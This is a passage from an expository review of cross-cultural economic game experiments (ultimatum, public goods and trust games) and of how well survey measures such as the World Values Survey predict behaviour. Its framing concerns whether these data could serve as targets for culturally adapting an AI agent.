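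Like the figure for the Inglehart-Welzel map, the 47 per cent refers only to differences between group averages. Differences between societies accounted for about 12 per cent of the variation in individual offers. The two measures explain about half of that, or roughly 6 per cent of the variation in individual offers.

Critics have questioned what the market result means. The fieldworkers already knew how people had played when they ranked the societies, which could have influenced the order. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings are subjective, and they tested the effect of small errors by swapping each pair of societies adjacent in the ranking. The associations held after every swap. An outside expert who had not seen the results also ranked the societies by political complexity, and his order correlated at 0.9 with Henrich's. This check covers only one component of the market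 index, because nobody made a similar blind ranking of market integration or cooperation.

In a commentary printed with the article, Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban object that researchers cannot assign people to cultures at random, so the market finding allows a very wide range of interpretations. Trade might teach people to deal fairly with strangers, communities that already treated strangers fairly might find it easier to trade, or some third factor might produce both. Henrich and colleagues agree that their data cannot show the direction of cause and effect.

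Evidence from within societies gives less support to the idea that trade makes people share. If it did, the people who trade most should offer most. Wage labour had no detectable relation to ultimatum offers in six of the groups, and the Orma were the only clear exception. Formal schooling, wealth, age and sex did not consistently predict offers either. The study's explanation is that people learn norms from their community, so someone who never goes to market may still pick up the habits of neighbours who do. This explanation fits the Tsimane less well. Researchers ran the games in five Tsimane villages at different distances from the only market town. The villages differed from one another, but the nearer ones were no more generous.

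Later fieldwork addressed some of these weaknesses. In a funding proposal, Henrich and Ensminger noted that the project's researchers often had extensive records of players' wealth and income, many of them based on direct observation. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010) replaced the ranking of market integration with a measurement of the percentage of calories people buy. In 15 populations, buying more food was again associated with fairer offers. Belonging to a world religion was associated with fairness on some measures but not all, and people in larger communities punished unfairness more. Measuring purchased calories addresses the criticism that the rankings were subjective, but the result is still a correlation.

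*Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* (2006) had already used the later games to study punishment. People in all 15 populations were willing to give up money to punish a very unequal division, but the amount of punishment varied greatly. Populations that punished more also tended to give more away, which suggests that sharing and the enforcement of sharing develop together.

### Games as a mirror of local institutions

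Henrich and colleagues think that many players made sense of an unfamiliar game by relating it to a similar situation in their own lives. The best evidence comes from the Orma, who immediately compared the public goods game to the *harambee*, a collection that a community holds to build a school or a road, and called it "the harambee game". Richer households are supposed to give more to a harambee, and richer players did contribute more in the experiment. Wealth was the only characteristic that predicted contributions. It made no difference in the ultimatum game, which did not remind the Orma of the harambee.

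The authors find parallels for several of the other results:

- **Lamalera.** After a successful whale hunt, a designated person carefully divides the catch into fixed shares for the crew, the sailmaker and others in the community. The sum in the experiment was worth ten days' wages, so dividing it may have felt like dividing a whale.
- **Au and Gnau.** Accepting a gift in these villages, even an unwanted one, creates a debt that the giver can call in at an inconvenient time, and an unpaid debt lowers the receiver's standing. People often refuse very large gifts for this reason, which could explain why they turned down more than half of the money.
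- **Aché.** A successful hunter often leaves his catch outside the camp for others to find, and the camp shares the meat equally among the other households. Almost all Aché proposers offered 40 per cent or more.
- **Hadza.** The Hadza also share meat widely, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait for nightfall to smuggle meat into their shelters. They share because they fear gossip and exclusion. Their proposers made low offers, and their responders often punished them.
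- **Machiguenga and Tsimane.** Families in both societies cooperate little with outsiders and worry little about public opinion. Both made low offers and hardly ever refused one.

These explanations came after the results, and ethnographers know enough about a society to find a parallel for almost any outcome. If the Hadza had made generous offers, their extensive sharing of meat would have explained that too. In the Aché case, the researcher also explained the rules by comparing the ultimatum game to the way the Aché share the fat of hunted animals, so he may have prompted them to treat the money like meat. The Orma case is stronger because the players drew the comparison without help, and because it accounts for a difference between two games within one society.

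Play in the games could mirror daily life for two reasons. Daily life may give people a general disposition, so that someone raised in Lamalera is more fair-minded in all sorts of situations. Alternatively, a game may trigger a specific local rule, such as the rule for a harambee, that doesn't affect behaviour in other situations. Across the six societies that played both games, average ultimatum offers and public goods contributions correlated at 0.79, which favours a general disposition, although six data points prove little. The behaviour of wealthy Orma favours a specific rule. Henrich and colleagues suspect that both mechanisms operate, to degrees that vary by place.

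How an AI designer could use the results depends on which account is right. A general disposition towards fairness would be useful to an agent in many tasks. But if the Orma were following the rule for a harambee, an agent that copied their contributions would act appropriately when a village builds a school, and might split a bill wrongly.

In another commentary on the article, the game theorist Ken Binmore accepts that inexperienced players begin with whatever social norm the game brings to mind, but he objects to treating this first response as a settled preference. He cites an experiment in which people played a public goods game ten times, with new partners each time, and by the end about 90 per cent of them contributed nothing. On this view, a single round shows the norm people bring to the game, while repeated rounds show what they do once they have learned how it works. Someone who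 wants evidence of local norms could accept Binmore's argument and still prefer the single round.

Behaviour in these games does not always follow the boundaries of a named culture. Achuar and Quichua people in the same Ecuadorian community intermarry and interact constantly, yet Achuar proposers offered 43 per cent and Quichua proposers 25 per cent. The researcher paired players at random, so both groups faced the same risk of refusal. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 per cent and those in smaller camps 27 per cent, although people move freely between camps. The Torguud and the Kazakhs, by contrast, have very different cultures and histories but played alike.

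### Survey scores and ultimatum offers

The comparison with everyday institutions relied on ethnographers who knew each society well. An engineer is more likely to have a country's survey scores, which predict little about how people play the ultimatum game. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers and 25 countries. Proposers offered 40 per cent on average, and responders refused 16 per cent of offers. Offers did not differ significantly between regions of the world, but refusals did. Responders in Asia refused more often than those in the eastern United States, who refused more often than those in the western United States.

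The team then tested whether five survey measures predicted offers or refusals, controlling for features of the experiments such as the size of the sum. Two measures, individualism and power distance (the extent to which less powerful people accept inequality of power), came from Hofstede's questionnaires for IBM employees. The other three came from the WVS. The table shows the estimated change in offers or refusals, in percentage points, for a one-unit increase in a country's score, with standard errors in brackets.

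| Survey measure | Change in average offer | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism (Hofstede) | 0.006 (0.031) | −0.058 (0.079) |
| Power distance (Hofstede) | 0.034 (0.040) | 0.060 (0.087) |
| Respect for authority (WVS) | −1.562 (0.743) | −0.827 (1.396) |
| Trust in most people (WVS) | 1.504 (8.151) | 3.696 (13.842) |
| Belief that competition is good (WVS) | 0.474 (1.248) | 0.449 (1.945) |

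Of the measures, only respect for authority predicted offers, and none predicted refusals. The authority score is a country's position on the traditional to secular-rational dimension of the Inglehart-Welzel map, with higher values for more traditional countries. Oosterbeek and colleagues had expected proposers to offer less where people defer more to authority. The estimated effect is modest, at about five percentage points between Japan, which has the lowest score (−1.58), and Peru, which has the highest (1.75).

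Even this one success is doubtful. The team tested ten relationships, and if none were real and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40 per cent chance of at least one passing the usual threshold of significance. Twelve of the 25 countries had no authority score, so the analysts gave them the average. Peru was the most traditional country in the data, and its very low offer of 26 per cent came from 21 pairs of Machiguenga, who have few ties to national life and can hardly represent the Peruvians who answered the WVS.

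Despite these failures, values may still be relevant to bargaining, because the estimate for trust is very imprecise. In Peru, 5 per cent of people say that most people can be trusted, compared with 66 per cent in Sweden. The data are consistent with offers in a country as trusting as Sweden being anywhere from about 9 points lower to 11 points higher than in a country as distrustful as Peru.

Game results for a country can be as unreliable as the survey scores. Roth and colleagues found higher offers in the United States than in Japan, but a later study by Buchan and others found the opposite. Oosterbeek and colleagues attribute this conflict to the common practice of recruiting players in one city per country. Such samples can't show whether Pittsburgh differs more from Tokyo than from New York. A national survey average and the choices of one city's students also describe different groups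 of people, so they could differ even if both were accurate.

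## Civic norms in surveys and cooperation in public goods games

Oosterbeek and colleagues tried to predict bargaining from survey questions about authority, trust and competition, none of which concerns dividing money with a stranger. Other questions in the World Values Survey (WVS) are much closer to the public goods game, in which a player can profit from a common fund without contributing to it. Interviewers ask whether people can justify cheating on taxes, claiming state benefits they are not entitled to, and avoiding the fare on public transport. Someone who does these things also benefits from what others pay for. If stated values predict behaviour in any game, they should predict it in the public goods game.

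Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, made this comparison with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, from Boston to Muscat. The cities were in 15 countries, with both Zurich and St. Gallen in Switzerland. The students were of similar age, came from middle-class or upper-middle-class families and usually did not know one another. The team wanted the participant pools to differ as little as possible except in their societies.

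### The payoffs

The students played at computers in anonymous groups of four, and each group stayed together for ten rounds. In every round each player received 20 tokens, which the experimenters later exchanged for money, and decided how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member.

The incentives are the same as in the public goods game in the first section. If all four players contribute everything, each earns 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the three earn 24 each and the free rider earns 44.

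The team also ran a ten-round version with punishment. After seeing what the others had contributed, each player could assign up to ten deduction points to each of them. Each point cost the punisher one token and the target three, and targets did not learn who had punished them. If the three contributors in the last example each spend two tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 18 tokens and ends with 26, less than the 32 that full cooperation would have brought. The punishers end with 22 each. A contributor who leaves the punishing to the other two keeps 24, so contributors are tempted to free ride on punishment as well.

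The free rider can also punish. If he spends three tokens to punish one of the contributors, her earnings fall from 24 to 15, which is less than she would have earned if nobody had contributed.

### Punishing people who contribute

Students in different cities punished free riders to a similar extent but differed greatly in antisocial punishment, the punishment of people who contributed at least as much as the punisher. Antisocial punishment was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and heaviest in Muscat and Athens. In some participant pools, players punished these contributors as harshly as they punished free riders.

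In the version with punishment, average contributions ranged from 29 per cent of the tokens in Athens to 90 per cent in Boston. Contributions were lower in pools with more antisocial punishment (rank correlation −0.90). In most pools, low contributors gave significantly more in the round after they were punished, but this effect was much weaker where antisocial punishment was common. Students who expect to be punished whether or not they contribute have little reason to give more.

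The correlation does not show that antisocial punishment alone keeps contributions low. Contributions already differed between pools in the first round of this version, before anyone had experienced punishment, and the pools that started with low contributions later punished more antisocially. Something the students brought with them, such as their expectations of one another, must also have mattered.

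One motive for antisocial punishment is revenge. Across all pools, players who received more punishment in one round punished contributors more in the next, although the effect was not significant in seven of the 16 pools when each was analysed separately. Players could not tell who had punished them, so they may have retaliated against high contributors as the most likely suspects. Herrmann and colleagues also mention a taste for dominance, hostility to anyone who deviates from the group, and resentment of "do-gooders" who make others look bad. The last two recall the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, who often refused ultimatum offers of more than half.

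Antisocial punishment is defined relative to the punisher's own contribution, which can make the behaviour look stranger than it was. A student who contributes 3 tokens and punishes someone who contributed 5 counts as an antisocial punisher, although by most standards both are free riding. In *Who punishes?* (Andrews, 2024), Talbot Andrews reanalysed the same data using the target's absolute contribution. For each additional token they contributed, players generally received 0.05 to 0.10 points less punishment. The pattern held in nearly every city. There was no significant relationship in Riyadh and Muscat, but larger contributions did not attract more punishment anywhere. The data therefore show that contributing gave students little or no protection in some places, but they do not show a norm against contributing in any society.

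### What the survey score predicted

Herrmann and colleagues used the WVS answers about taxes, benefits and fares to build a national score for what they call norms of civic cooperation. They scored the answers from 1 (fully justified) to 10 (never justified), the reverse of the card that interviewers show. Scores in the experiment's countries ranged from 6.91 to 9.79, almost the whole range of the 81 countries with data.

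This score measures stated values, recording what respondents themselves condemn rather than what they think others do or condemn. Scores also cluster near the top of the scale, with a world average of 8.64 out of 10. In a country that scores 9.79, at least 79 per cent of the answers must have been 10, because every other answer is at least one point lower.

The researchers expected people in countries with strict civic norms to punish free riders more and contributors less. They also considered the *rule of law*, an index of how much people trust and obey their society's rules, which also covers the quality of the police and the courts. Where people trust the courts, they may be less inclined to take revenge themselves. The table shows how the two measures relate to punishment, with standard errors in brackets. All estimates control for the players' contributions and social background.

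| Measure | Punishment of free riders | Antisocial punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Civic norms, without rule of law | 0.410 (0.154) | −1.093 (0.326) |
| Civic norms, controlling for rule of law | 0.371 (0.155) | −0.740 (0.371) |
| Rule of law, without civic norms | 0.164 (0.111) | −0.641 (0.221) |
| Rule of law, controlling for civic norms | 0.067 (0.110) | −0.618 (0.254) |

As predicted, students from countries with stricter stated civic norms punished free riders more and contributors less. The model's coefficients describe an underlying inclination to punish, which produces points only when it is strong enough, so a coefficient of −1.093 is not a number of points. The signs and the comparisons between rows are easier to interpret. Controlling for the rule of law hardly changes the estimate for free riders, but it reduces the estimate for antisocial punishment by about a third. Part of the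 apparent effect of values may therefore reflect how well a country's institutions work.

This is a better result for surveys than the attempt to predict ultimatum offers, but it is less certain than its standard errors indicate. The team calculated them as if each group of four were independent, but all groups in a city share one national score, so about 280 groups supply at most 15 different values of the civic norms measure. The estimate of −0.740 is barely twice its standard error, and correcting for the shared scores would probably make it statistically insignificant. Other differences between the countries could also produce the same pattern.

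As in the ultimatum comparison, the survey respondents and the players were different people. Herrmann and colleagues argue that students absorb the norms of the society they grow up in. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. The regressions in the table concern punishment, so they do not show that people in countries with strict civic norms contribute more when nobody can punish them.

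### Which rules reveal the norm?

An engineer might treat a pool's average contribution as the local norm of cooperation. The table shows this average, in tokens out of 20, for both versions of the game.

| Participant pool | Without punishment | With punishment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 | +6.2 |
| Dnipropetrovsk | 10.6 | 10.9 | +0.3 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 | +2.4 |
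| St. Gallen | 10.1 | 16.7 | +6.6 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 | −0.1 |
| Samara | 9.7 | 11.7 | +2.0 |
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 | +8.7 |
| Zurich | 9.3 | 16.2 | +6.9 |
| Bonn | 9.2 | 14.5 | +5.3 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 | +5.9 |
| Seoul | 7.9 | 14.7 | +6.8 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 | −0.7 |
| Nottingham | 6.9 | 15.0 | +8.1 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 | −0.7 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 | +1.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 | +9.2 |

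Students in Melbourne contributed less than any other pool when they could not punish other players, but almost three times as much when they could, which put them in the middle of the ranking. Muscat was slightly ahead of Boston without punishment and far behind it with punishment. The rank correlation between contributions in the two versions is only about 0.3, so a pool's rank in one is a weak predictor of its rank in the other.

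It is therefore hard to say what the revealed norm in Melbourne is. One version of the game suggests a rule of contributing a quarter of one's money, and the other suggests 70 per cent. The contributions fit two explanations. The students could have believed throughout that everyone should contribute, but followed this belief only when they could enforce it, or they could have had no such belief and wanted only to avoid losing tokens.

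A player who pays to punish a contributor may be retaliating for an earlier punishment rather than expressing disapproval of contributing. Students in Boston and Athens both punished free riders, which suggests they agree that free riding is wrong, but their different treatment of contributors does not necessarily mean they hold different norms about contributing.

Contributions also depended heavily on what happened within each group. Herrmann and colleagues predicted each group's later contributions from its first-round contributions and the two kinds of punishment, which accounted for 60 per cent of the variation between groups. Adding the city where the group played raised this only to 67 per cent. Culture could still have influenced later contributions by shaping how groups started and punished. Even so, an average for Athens describes how a set of groups developed over ten rounds, and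 an individual Athenian's idea of the right contribution could be quite different.

### Beliefs about other players

Weber, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *The Behavioral Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation across Culturally Diverse Societies*, separated people's willingness to cooperate from their expectations. They recruited 388 students in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey and used the same payoffs, but had them play only one round without punishment and one with it. Before the punishment version, each student filled in a table of how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three. They also guessed that average and earned money for accuracy.

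*Conditional cooperators*, who give more when others give more, were the most common type in all four countries. The American and British students raised their contributions by about 0.44 tokens for each additional token from the others, and the Moroccan and Turkish students by about 0.29. Without punishment, the Americans contributed 7.1 tokens on average, the British 7.9, the Moroccans 4.6 and the Turks 5.7. In a simulation, differences in beliefs about others accounted for 37 per cent of the gap between the two pairs of countries, and differences in willingness to cooperate for 14 per cent.

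Beliefs about what others would contribute explain the Moroccan contributions better than the Turkish ones. Moroccan students expected 6.2 tokens from the others. Turkish students expected 8.4, close to the British figure of 8.7, but still contributed over two tokens less than the British. Much of the gap also remains unexplained. But where beliefs matter, a low contribution reflects what a player expects of others at least as much as what she values, so it is partly evidence of what the first section called a descriptive norm.

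The study also casts doubt on antisocial punishment as a stable cultural trait. Weber and colleagues expected more of it in Morocco and Turkey, but it was similar in all four countries and slightly more common in the United States and Britain. Their game had a single round, which left no time for the feuds that can develop over ten rounds in a fixed group. Their punishment was also milder, as each token spent removed two tokens instead of three. Feuds are probably not the whole explanation, because earlier one-shot experiments they cite found antisocial punishment among Russians and hardly any among the Swiss.

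The difference in how punishment affects contributions did reappear. The option to punish raised contributions significantly in the United States and Britain but not in Morocco or Turkey. The American and British students expected more punishment for free riding than actually occurred, which may be why they contributed more.

### Strict norms and large lies

Herrmann and colleagues treated a higher civic norms score as a sign of stronger norms. Aycinena, Rentschler, Beranek and Schulz investigated whether stricter norms always go with better behaviour. The slides for an early stage of their project, *Injunctive and Descriptive Social Norms regarding Cheating* (Aycinena, Rentschler and colleagues, 2015), describe the method. Students roll a die in private and report the result. A report of one to five earns that number of money units, and a six earns nothing. The experimenters cannot tell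 whether any individual student lied, but if everyone is honest, only about one report in six will be a five.

The students also rated how socially appropriate lies were, from very small lies to very large ones. They earned money for matching the most common rating, so the ratings measure an injunctive norm. Some students expected others to judge large lies more severely than small ones, but in this early sample, 17 of 59 students in Nottingham, 25 of 65 in Guatemala City and 45 of 88 in Izmir gave every lie the same rating.

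*Social norms and dishonesty across societies* (Aycinena, Rentschler and colleagues, 2022) reports experiments in ten countries on five continents. People who perceived a small lie to be as unacceptable as a large one were more likely to tell the largest possible lie.

Aycinena and colleagues explain this by weighing what a person gains from a lie against the discomfort it causes. Suppose a student rolls a one. Reporting a three would earn her two extra units, and reporting a five would earn four. If any lie causes her discomfort worth three units, the small lie leaves her one unit worse off than honesty and the large lie one unit better off, so she reports a five. If the discomfort instead grows with the lie, and is worth one unit for the small lie and four for the large one, the small lie leaves her one unit better off and the large lie no better off, so she reports a three. A norm that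 condemns all lies equally may prevent some people from lying, but it gives those who do lie no reason to choose a smaller lie. Schulz makes the same point in Reynolds's *Jonathan Schulz's study, "Social Norms and Dishonesty across Societies"*, a summary from his university.

Aycinena and colleagues also examined attitudes to tax evasion, benefit fraud and fare dodging, the three subjects of the civic norms score. People with very strict attitudes were also more likely to tell the largest lie. The survey part covered more than 3,000 people in 26 countries, according to Reynolds. In a further comparison of about 100 countries, those with more people who held such strict attitudes often had more electoral fraud, more corruption and a larger shadow economy.

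Dishonesty might also explain the result for civic attitudes. Someone who is willing to lie about a die may be just as willing to exaggerate their disapproval of tax evasion. Dishonesty is less likely to explain the result for the paid norm ratings, where a flattering answer earns nothing. Carelessness could explain that result, however, since a student who gives every lie the same rating to finish quickly will appear to have very strict norms.

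The result exposes a weakness in the average that Herrmann and colleagues used. Suppose that everybody in country G gives tax evasion a 9, while in country H 80 per cent give it a 10 and 20 per cent a 5. Both countries average 9, but if Aycinena and colleagues are right, H has many more people who, if they evaded tax at all, would evade a great deal.

The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because lying about a die roll and punishing a contributor are different behaviours. They also compared different countries. Herrmann and colleagues worked in rich and middle-income countries, while the comparison of about 100 countries includes many poor ones, where Schulz says very strict norms are common. A high civic norms score does not reliably show that people follow the rules, because the score can rise when more people condemn cheating in general or when more people refuse to distinguish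 minor cheating from serious cheating.

### How much modern societies differ

A third study gives reason to doubt that there are large differences to explain. In *Cross-Cultural Variation in Cooperation*, Spadaro, Graf and colleagues (2022) combined 1,506 studies in which people in 70 societies could cooperate with strangers at a cost to themselves. After correcting for ten features of the experiments, they found very little variation between societies, and grouping the societies by culture explained none of it. None of the factors in their 17 preregistered hypotheses, such as trust, religion, collectivism and the rule of law, explained differences in cooperation. An analysis of 514 studies from 41 American states led to the same conclusions.

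The range from 29 to 90 per cent, which seems to conflict with this, comes from the version with punishment. Without punishment, contributions ran only from 25 to 58 per cent. Averaging over different designs can also hide differences. Across both versions of the game, Melbourne averages 9.5 tokens and Dnipropetrovsk 10.8, although students in the two cities behaved quite differently in each version.

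Another explanation is that differences between experiments obscured differences between societies. Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on Cooperation*, point out that 85 per cent of the studies in the meta-analysis used students or similarly unrepresentative groups and 80 per cent used Western samples. The experiments also differed in group size, payment, communication and opportunities to punish, and statistical corrections for so many differences are imprecise.

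Andre and colleagues avoided these problems by putting one game into the Gallup World Poll, a survey with nationally representative samples, in 125 countries. More than 50,000 people each decided whether to cooperate with a stranger from their own country. Cooperating reduced a player's payment, and if both players cooperated, the researchers donated to a climate charity. Some randomly chosen participants received the money they had played for.

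On average 69 per cent of people cooperated, but national rates ranged from 28 to 92 per cent. Each country had about 400 participants, so sampling error would usually shift a national rate by only about five percentage points. Countries with larger differences in their WVS answers also had larger differences in cooperation. Cooperation was higher where civic values and the rule of law were stronger, which broadly supports the association Herrmann and colleagues found in a few cities. An earlier experiment with about 18,000 people, *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano and colleagues, 2021), also used the same game in every country. People favoured their compatriots to a similar degree everywhere, while overall cooperation varied between countries.

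The choice of a climate charity complicates the comparison because people may keep the money for reasons unrelated to cooperating with strangers, such as doubting that climate change matters or that the charity will use the money well. Andre and colleagues reply that their measure correlates with vaccination, blood donation and behaviour in other cooperation experiments. The game also had only one round and no punishment, so it cannot test the findings on antisocial punishment.

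The evidence supports real differences between societies in cooperation with strangers, because studies that used one game everywhere keep finding them. The meta-analysis gives good reason not to treat a result from one city's laboratory as a national trait. Changing the rules can affect cooperation as much as changing the country, and the rules also affect which country appears more cooperative. Stated civic norms have some relation to behaviour, but the survey questions that most closely match a game have shown only an association across countries and have not provided a reliable way to predict what people will do under a particular set of rules.

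In *The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations*, Malthouse and colleagues (2026) let players spend money on protecting themselves or on a solution that protected everyone. People in countries with more hierarchical values tended to prefer private solutions, and those in countries that value harmony preferred public ones. In every country, inequality grew, and poorer players often had no protection because the group failed to fund the public solution.

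The 125-country experiment appeared in *Science* as *Homo cooperans* (2026), now with 101,123 participants. Cooperation depended on people's preferences, their beliefs about how many others would cooperate, and injunctive norms. The strength of these influences varied between countries. Beliefs may matter especially in this game because a player who cooperates alone gives up money without producing a donation. The University of Bonn (2026) reports that better-educated people cooperated more, which suggests that student samples may overstate a country's cooperation.

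In 124 of the 125 countries, people also underestimated how cooperative their compatriots were, according to The Star's *People are more eager to work together than we think, research shows* (2026). Overall, people expected 47 per cent of others to cooperate, but 69 per cent did. Both figures count as descriptive norms, but an AI system that matched people's beliefs would cooperate much less often than one that matched their behaviour.

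## Trust and honesty in surveys and in behaviour

The previous section compared countries' survey scores on civic norms with the behaviour of other people in those countries. Trust researchers have given the same participants both a survey question and a paid game, so they can check whether someone who says they trust people also hands their money to a stranger.

The trust question comes from the American General Social Survey, which began in 1972, and the World Values Survey (WVS) uses it too. Interviewers ask whether "most people can be trusted" or whether one cannot be too careful with others. Economists have used the percentage who choose the trusting answer to explain why some countries grow faster or have less corruption. But two equally trusting people may answer differently because one thinks of her neighbours and the other of strangers in a city.

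The natural test of a survey question about trust is the trust game, in which an investor sends money to a trustee, who may return some of it. If the question measures trust, investors who give the trusting answer should send more.

### Harvard and Germany

In *Measuring Trust*, Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues (2000) compared Harvard undergraduates' survey answers with their behaviour in a trust game. They surveyed 258 students, 196 of whom played the game three to four weeks later. Each investor could send up to $15 to a trustee, and the experimenters doubled the amount sent. Investors who had said that most people can be trusted sent only 22 cents more than the others. But when trustees had given that answer, the share they returned was about 11 percentage points larger, or roughly $3 more if they had received $30. An index of three similar questions correlated at 0.34 with the money returned.

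Students' survey answers about trusting others predicted how trustworthy they were in the game, but not how much they trusted. Glaeser and colleagues concluded that the best way to find out whether someone is trustworthy is to ask whether they trust others. Students who rated their own trustworthiness highly returned no more money than anyone else.

The failure to find a link with trust is weaker evidence against one than it seems. Partners met before the game, and 71 per cent of investors sent the full $15, which left little variation to explain. The 22-cent difference had a standard error of $1.02, so the data are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about $1.80 less to $2.20 more.

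Fehr, Fischbacher and colleagues (2002), in *A Nation-Wide Laboratory*, doubted that results from Harvard would hold for a whole population. They added a game to a survey of a representative German sample, and 429 of the 442 people interviewed agreed to play. Both players started with €10, and the experimenters doubled every euro that either sent to the other. Participants sealed their decisions in envelopes so the interviewer could not see them. In this sample, a belief that people are trustworthy correlated with the amount sent (0.14), but none of the trust questions predicted the amount returned.

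The two studies used different questions, which may explain why this result looks like the reverse of the Harvard one. The German measure combined three statements, one of them about caution towards strangers. At Harvard, too, questions about strangers predicted sending better than the general question did. Students who disagreed with the statement that you can't trust strangers anymore sent $2.21 more than those who agreed. Only two of the twelve attitude measures that Glaeser and colleagues tried predicted sending, which could be luck, but both were about strangers, and both predicted sending only when the partners were strangers to each other.

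Both teams also found that people's reports of their past behaviour predicted trust better than their opinions of people in general. They asked how often people lend money or possessions to friends and leave their door unlocked. An index of these habits correlated with the amount sent at 0.22 at Harvard and 0.29 in Germany. Such questions would be hard to use across countries, though, since leaving a door unlocked also depends on the local burglary rate.

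Naef and Schupp (2009), in *Measuring Trust*, list further studies on both sides of the dispute and attribute part of the confusion to the wording of the WVS question, which makes people choose between trust and caution although a person can be both trusting and careful. They cite a comparison in which Japanese students appeared more trusting than American students on the standard question. When the researchers asked about trust and caution separately, the American students were both more trusting and more cautious. An engineer who used the standard answers as a target would therefore have ranked the two countries in the wrong order on trust.

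### Separating beliefs from preferences

The game may be the worse measure of trust. An investor may send money because she expects to get it back, because she enjoys a gamble, or because she thinks it unfair that she has money and the trustee has none. Only the expectation is trust in the ordinary sense. In *Understanding Trust*, Sapienza, Toldra-Simats and Zingales set out to separate this expectation from the other motives.

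The study used data from 502 business students in Chicago who played a trust game. Investors had $50, trustees started with nothing, and the experimenters tripled the amount sent. Each student first chose how much to send as an investor, then guessed how much a trustee would return for each possible amount, and finally played as a trustee with a different partner. Students earned money for accurate guesses. A lottery and a public goods game separately measured each student's risk tolerance and willingness to cooperate.

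Students who said that most people can be trusted sent about $2.50 more, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference fell to $1.59 when the analysts controlled for how much students expected to get back on a transfer of $50. This expectation was a much stronger predictor: students sent 15 cents more for each extra dollar they expected back. Students who were more tolerant of risk or more willing to cooperate also sent more, so the amount sent reflects both beliefs and preferences.

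Small transfers may have little to do with trust. An investor who sends *s* keeps 50 − *s*, and the trustee receives 3*s*, so sending $12.50 leaves each player with $37.50. Somebody who dislikes unequal outcomes could therefore send that amount without expecting anything back. The data fit this explanation, because students' guesses about transfers of $20 or more predicted how much they sent, but their guesses about small transfers did not.

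The survey answer, by contrast, was mainly related to beliefs. Students who gave the trusting answer expected more back on large transfers. After correcting for noise in the answers, Sapienza and colleagues estimated that these students expected 50 per cent more back on a transfer of $50. Students who tolerated risk were also more likely to say that most people can be trusted, so the question does not measure belief alone either.

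Trusting answers may have predicted trustworthiness at Harvard because, as Sapienza and colleagues suggest, people guess how others will behave by consulting themselves. In Chicago, students returned about 60 cents more as trustees for every extra dollar they expected from a trustee. A business student among other business students has good reason to think they resemble her, so her answer about "most people" partly describes her own conduct. A German pensioner thinking about the whole country has less reason to generalise from himself, which would explain why the link disappeared in the national sample.

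The explanation is plausible, but its authors call it a conjecture, and none of these experiments varied how similar the participants were. It also may not be needed to reconcile the results on trust itself, because the Harvard sample was too small to detect an effect of the size found in Chicago. The Chicago effect of $2.50 was 5 per cent of the investor's money. The same share of the Harvard stake is 75 cents, which is well within the range consistent with the Harvard data.

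When choosing a target, the separation of motives matters more than the dispute. A survey answer about trust mostly reflects what the respondent believes about other people, so it is closer to a descriptive norm than to a value. An AI agent would misread a low score if it concluded that people *prefer* to be suspicious.

### From individuals to countries

Cultural adaptation usually relies on national figures, and these can be related even if individual answers and choices are not. In an invented example, 7 in 10 people in country J and 2 in 10 in country K say that most people can be trusted. Everyone in J, including the cautious, has learned from experience that strangers usually return money, so in a trust game they send an average of 6 units out of 10, whichever answer they gave. In K the average is 4, again for both answers. Within either country, a person's answer doesn't help predict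 what she will send, but the country with more trusting answers also has larger transfers.

*Measures of Interpersonal Trust*, a working paper for the OECD (Carlin, Love and Smith, 2017), gives one reason to expect different results within countries and between them. All participants in a national experiment face the same pool of partners, so differences among them come mostly from personality. Differences between countries can also reflect how trustworthy people there are.

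Johnson and Mislin had earlier combined 151 trust-game samples from 35 countries, with more than 23,000 participants. They found that investors sent more in countries where more people gave the trusting answer in the WVS. The answers were unrelated to how much trustees returned, which is the opposite of the Harvard pattern. Carlin and colleagues enlarged this collection and added data on individuals. The table shows the correlation between answers to the trust question and money sent in each comparison.

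| Comparison | Number | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals in seven countries | 2,375 people | 0.11 |
| Average of each study and its country's survey result | 167 studies | 0.22 |
| Country averages | 36 countries | 0.29 |

The correlation rises with the level of aggregation, as expected from the argument about shared partners, but it never becomes large. For country averages it is 0.29, which means that survey answers account for about 8 per cent of the variation between countries in the average amount sent. With only 36 countries, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 8 times in 100, so the result for country averages is less certain than the result for studies.

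Noise is the other reason for the weak link among individuals. When researchers in Spain and Colombia asked the same people the trust question again after seven months, their answers from the two rounds correlated at only 0.46 and 0.42. Choices in the trust game were about as unstable. In Germany, Naef and Schupp had also found that scores on their own scale of trust in strangers correlated at only 0.48 over six weeks. Averaging over a whole country cancels much of this noise, but the data on individuals still contain it.

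Carlin and colleagues estimated how strong the individual correlation would be without the noise in the survey answers. For a simple correlation, the correction amounts to dividing by the square root of the question's reliability:

0.11 / √0.44 ≈ 0.17

Also correcting for inconsistency in how people play the game would raise the correlation between individuals' survey answers and their behaviour to roughly 0.25. That is close to the correlations between countries, so measurement noise alone could explain most of the gap between the individual and country levels. Even so, a perfectly measured survey answer would leave most of a person's behaviour in the game unexplained.

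The strength of the link also differs from place to place. Among the samples in the OECD paper, it ranged from 0.05 in Spain to 0.30 in Mexico. Holm and Danielson compared Sweden and Tanzania and found that survey answers were related to trust-game choices only in Sweden. In an incentivised trust game in India, answers to the WVS question reflected people's stable expectations of others in general, but not their short-term beliefs about their current partners. A designer therefore could not use the question to learn whether people trust a particular market or office.

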